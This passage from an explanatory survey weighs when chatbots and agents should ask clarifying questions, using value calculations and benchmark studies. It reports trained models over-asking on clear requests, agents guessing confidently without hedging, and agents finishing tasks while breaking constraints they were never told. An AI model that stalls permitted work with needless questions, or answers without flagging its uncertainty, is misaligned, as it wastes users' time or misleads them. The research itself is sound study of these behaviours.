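The middle column measures whether the model answered directly when the question was clear and its answer would have been right. Double-turn training did best on this measure and on F1. A separate model trained only to detect ambiguity better matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous, but an ambiguous question isn't always worth clarifying, because the model may be unable to use the reply. Still, choosing at random whether to ask for clarification gave most of the F1 gain over always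 answering directly.

The scoring rule also leaves out how common each interpretation is and how much of the user's time a question takes, both of which should affect the choice. Each wanted answer counts as one simulated user, so a rare interpretation has as much weight as a common one. A clarifying question wins if it serves even one more simulated user than the direct answer does. The tie rule rejects questions that gain nothing, but it doesn't require the gain to be worth the user's time.

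### What asking is worth

The medicine question illustrates a fuller calculation. If users say truthfully whether they work in healthcare and then receive the answer that suits them, the average value is 6.8 before subtracting for the delay and effort of the extra question. The best single answer is the technical one, which averages 5.2. Asking is better if the delay and effort reduce the value to the user by less than 1.6.

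The chatbot could also cover both cases in one reply, like the longer answer considered earlier. Clear headings might let a layperson stop after the plain part, which would raise the reply's value to them from 5 to 5.5 and its average value to 6.0. Asking is better than this only if it subtracts less than 0.8 points, which is under half of the 2 points a layperson gains from getting the plain answer instead of the technical one.

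The limit also depends on the information the chatbot already has, such as how the user worded the question. The last two rows of this table use the shares from the earlier example with two wordings.

| What the chatbot sees | Chance of a clinician | Best reply without asking | Its average value | Average value after asking | Highest cost at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful clue | 20% | Covers both cases | 6.00 | 6.80 | 0.80 |
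| Everyday wording | 3% | Plain answer | 5.86 | 6.11 | 0.24 |
| Technical wording | 69% | Technical answer | 8.15 | 8.77 | 0.62 |

A good guess therefore makes a question less valuable, even when some doubt remains.

The assistant could also give the plain answer first and offer a technical version. Laypeople can then stop reading, and only clinicians have to write again. If they all do, and writing again reduces the value to each of them by c, the average value is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (10 − c) = 6.8 − 0.2c. This is better than asking everyone first. But it fails if clinicians don't reply, and it is unsafe when acting on the wrong first answer could do harm.

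AI judges seem to prefer responses that cover several interpretations of a prompt to ones that ask for clarification. In their study of disputed comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues had a judge score responses to underspecified prompts. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The divisive WildBench requests they reviewed included six underspecified ones on which a chatbot had asked for clarification, and the response that asked lost in five of the six.

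Six cases is a very small sample, and the gap in scores doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. On the medicine question, a reply that covers both cases is better if the penalty for asking is more than 0.8. But the judge scored the question without the user's reply or the answer that would have followed, so it had no good way to tell a worthwhile question from a needless one. Training a chatbot on such scores would discourage both kinds of question.

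### Models that notice ambiguity and answer anyway

Perhaps models fail to ask because they don't notice that anything is missing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested this on ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the collection used for the double-turn test. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous.

Most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when the researchers asked them whether each question was ambiguous. But when the researchers just asked the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

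"Recognised" may overstate what the models did, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones without understanding any of them. Still, the models hardly ever acted on their own judgement, whether or not it was right.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer open models in May 2026, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and found that they asked more often. They removed the person or thing that each of 142 factual questions was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, with similar rates for all five.

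The rest of the time the models guessed, and their error rate on the questions they tried to answer rose from 39.1% with the full wording to 52.0% with the incomplete wording. Users would have had little warning, because the models hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, close to the 22.3% for complete ones. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers mentioned an assumption or the missing context.

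A question about "this chief" is much more obviously incomplete than a typical search question, so these results don't show that models now ask six times as often. Sadi and colleagues also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged questions. Still, the models usually guessed despite the obvious gap. GPT Sol, a stronger model, also seldom asked for missing facts in CARE-Bench's medical cases.

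### Rewards for when and what to ask

Two newer training methods reward the clarifying question as well as the final answer. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a test called AskBench from existing exam questions. A language model removes details the answer depends on and lists them. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. Another model plays the user, reveals details only when the tested model asks for them, and judges each turn.

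They used the same kind of data for training, with these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some items on the list | 0.8 |
| Asks about every item on the list | 1 |
| Gives a correct final answer | 1 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2 |

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way. Its accuracy on 400 incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, compared with 49.5% for GPT-4.1 and 56.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained model obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4% before training. The two larger models did so in only about 12% of cases, so they often reached the right answer without all the details.

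Better questions may not explain the whole gain in accuracy, because the small model evidently also became better at answering. After training, it answered 93.6% of complete medical exam questions correctly, up from 65.3%.

The trained model also asked questions when the request was already clear. On a separate set of tasks, the original model answered every clear request directly, while the trained one did so only 62.5% of the time. A version trained to correct users' false claims did so only 50% of the time. The published rates for clear tasks are all multiples of an eighth, so there may have been as few as eight of these tasks. But the training makes over-asking likely, because its dialogues started from questions with something missing or false, and the penalty for answering too early was more than twice the penalty for a pointless question.

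Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, included clear questions in training as well as ambiguous ones. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards the accuracy of the final answer and adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous question. It subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus.

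A further reward measures how much the user's reply helped:

0.3 × [ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)]

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities P, so the measure doesn't shift as training changes the model. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user only repeats the question when asked for more context, but answers "Which period are you asking about?" with the year, which makes the right figure much more probable.

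On the medicine question, suppose the frozen model gives the plain answer an 80% chance of being right and the technical answer 20%, and the user's reply shows which is right. The expression in brackets is then ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.22 for a layperson and ln(1 / 0.2) ≈ 1.61 for a clinician, or 0.50 on average. The average would still be 0.50 if clinicians gained almost nothing from the technical answer, because this reward, like a vote, doesn't measure how much better the right answer is.

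Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial tables. The first row shows Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt that let it choose whether to ask, and the other rows show versions trained with different parts of the reward.

| Training | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer F1 (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
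| Final answer and helpfulness of the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

With prompting alone, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The ambiguity bonus mainly taught it when to ask, and the other reward made its questions more useful.

About 61% of the full method's clarifying questions would be unnecessary on this dataset, because it asks for clarification on 26.0% of the clear questions and only about 16% of all the questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. It asked less often on two sets of trivia questions that it hadn't trained on, at 5.6% and 9.4%. Using the bonus also requires someone to label each training question as ambiguous or clear, and a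 labeller who never thinks of clinicians would label the medicine question as clear.

### Agents that can interrupt their users

Unclear instructions matter more when an AI agent works alone through a long task, because one wrong assumption can spoil many later steps. Questions also have greater downsides in such tasks. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list the interruption, the delay while work stops, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. They say an agent should ask when the value of the information outweighs these downsides, but they leave measuring the downsides to later work.

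They took tasks from three existing benchmarks and deleted information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. They then ran agents on the 285 resulting versions, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table covers two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (using software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair). Success means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

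| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | Success without asking | Success with asking | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 12% | 69% | 73% |
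| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Asking questions led to clear gains on MCP-Atlas, although every model still fell short of its success rate with complete instructions, which ranged from 87% to 100%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but in runs where they asked questions, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.73 and Sonnet 1.11. An AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its runs with questions. On code repair, though, GPT-5.2's tendency to ask gave it by far the largest gain.

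Most models also asked their questions badly. The judge's most common criticism was of question quality, mainly because agents packed several questions into one. Untangling such a message takes a user more effort than the number of questions suggests.

Agents can adjust how often they ask questions to how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Asking raised the average share of each task completed by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive. The agent asked the executive about half as many questions but kept about two-thirds of the benefit, which suggests that it mostly dropped its less useful questions.

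The same information may be worth less later in a task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of these incomplete tasks and supplied the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of steps. They turned off the tool for asking, so an agent's skill at noticing gaps didn't affect the result. These are success rates for tasks with a missing goal:

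| When the goal arrived | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro | TheAgentCompany (office work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 83% | 20% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 86% | 11% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% | 8% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% | 10% |
| After 70% | 39% | 81% | 8% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% | 12% |
| Never | 40% | 46% | 12% |

On MCP-Atlas, almost all the benefit of clarification was gone by the midpoint. These tasks usually take 6 to 20 steps, so 10% of the way through is the first or second step, and the agent in effect had to ask before it started. Clarifying a missing input, such as which file to use, remained somewhat useful until about halfway.

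Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents do worse with information supplied after the midpoint than with none. Their SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since agents did much better with a goal than without one, even when it arrived after 90% of the steps. The numbers vary widely because some of the groups are small. On MCP-Atlas, for example, the goal figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

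The researchers also recorded when three models asked for clarification unprompted in 300 office-work sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider these questions too late when the goal is missing. They base that on the other benchmarks, because supplying the goal early made no difference on the office tasks. Pu and colleagues had found much higher rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for these models on the same benchmark, so how often a model asks depends heavily on the set-up.

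In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence directly by running five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the programs that manage an agent's tools and the information it sees). Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint, and there were 20,160 runs in total. How often the agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models.

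Unclear goals lowered the share of runs that completed the task by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73.0 points. In one scheduling task, for example, the incomplete version left out a ban on looking at private material.

No one replied to the agents' requests in this test. To estimate what replies would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the same system's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, replies would have recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the constraints broken. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, but one that doesn't know about a rule can finish without noticing a problem. The ibuprofen question is closer to the case of the unknown rule,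 because it looks complete.

### Users who can't answer or don't reply

In the other experiments that measured the benefit of asking, a simulated user knew the missing fact and always replied to a relevant question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training assumes this cooperation. Real users may not know the answer, may misunderstand the question, or may leave.

People know whether they work in healthcare, but many couldn't report their latest kidney test result. If a user can't answer, the chatbot can give the reply that covers both cases. Suppose half of the people who send the medicine question can't answer the chatbot's question. The other half still gain 0.8 from being asked, so the average gain is 0.4, and asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.4.

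Users who leave are a bigger problem, because they get no answer. If getting no answer is worth 0 and a share q of users leaves, asking averages 6.8 × (1 − q) before any other deductions. This falls below the 6.0 for an answer covering both cases once about 12% of users leave. A simulation in which everyone stays leaves out that loss, so a developer would have to measure it with real users before deciding how much to reward a question.
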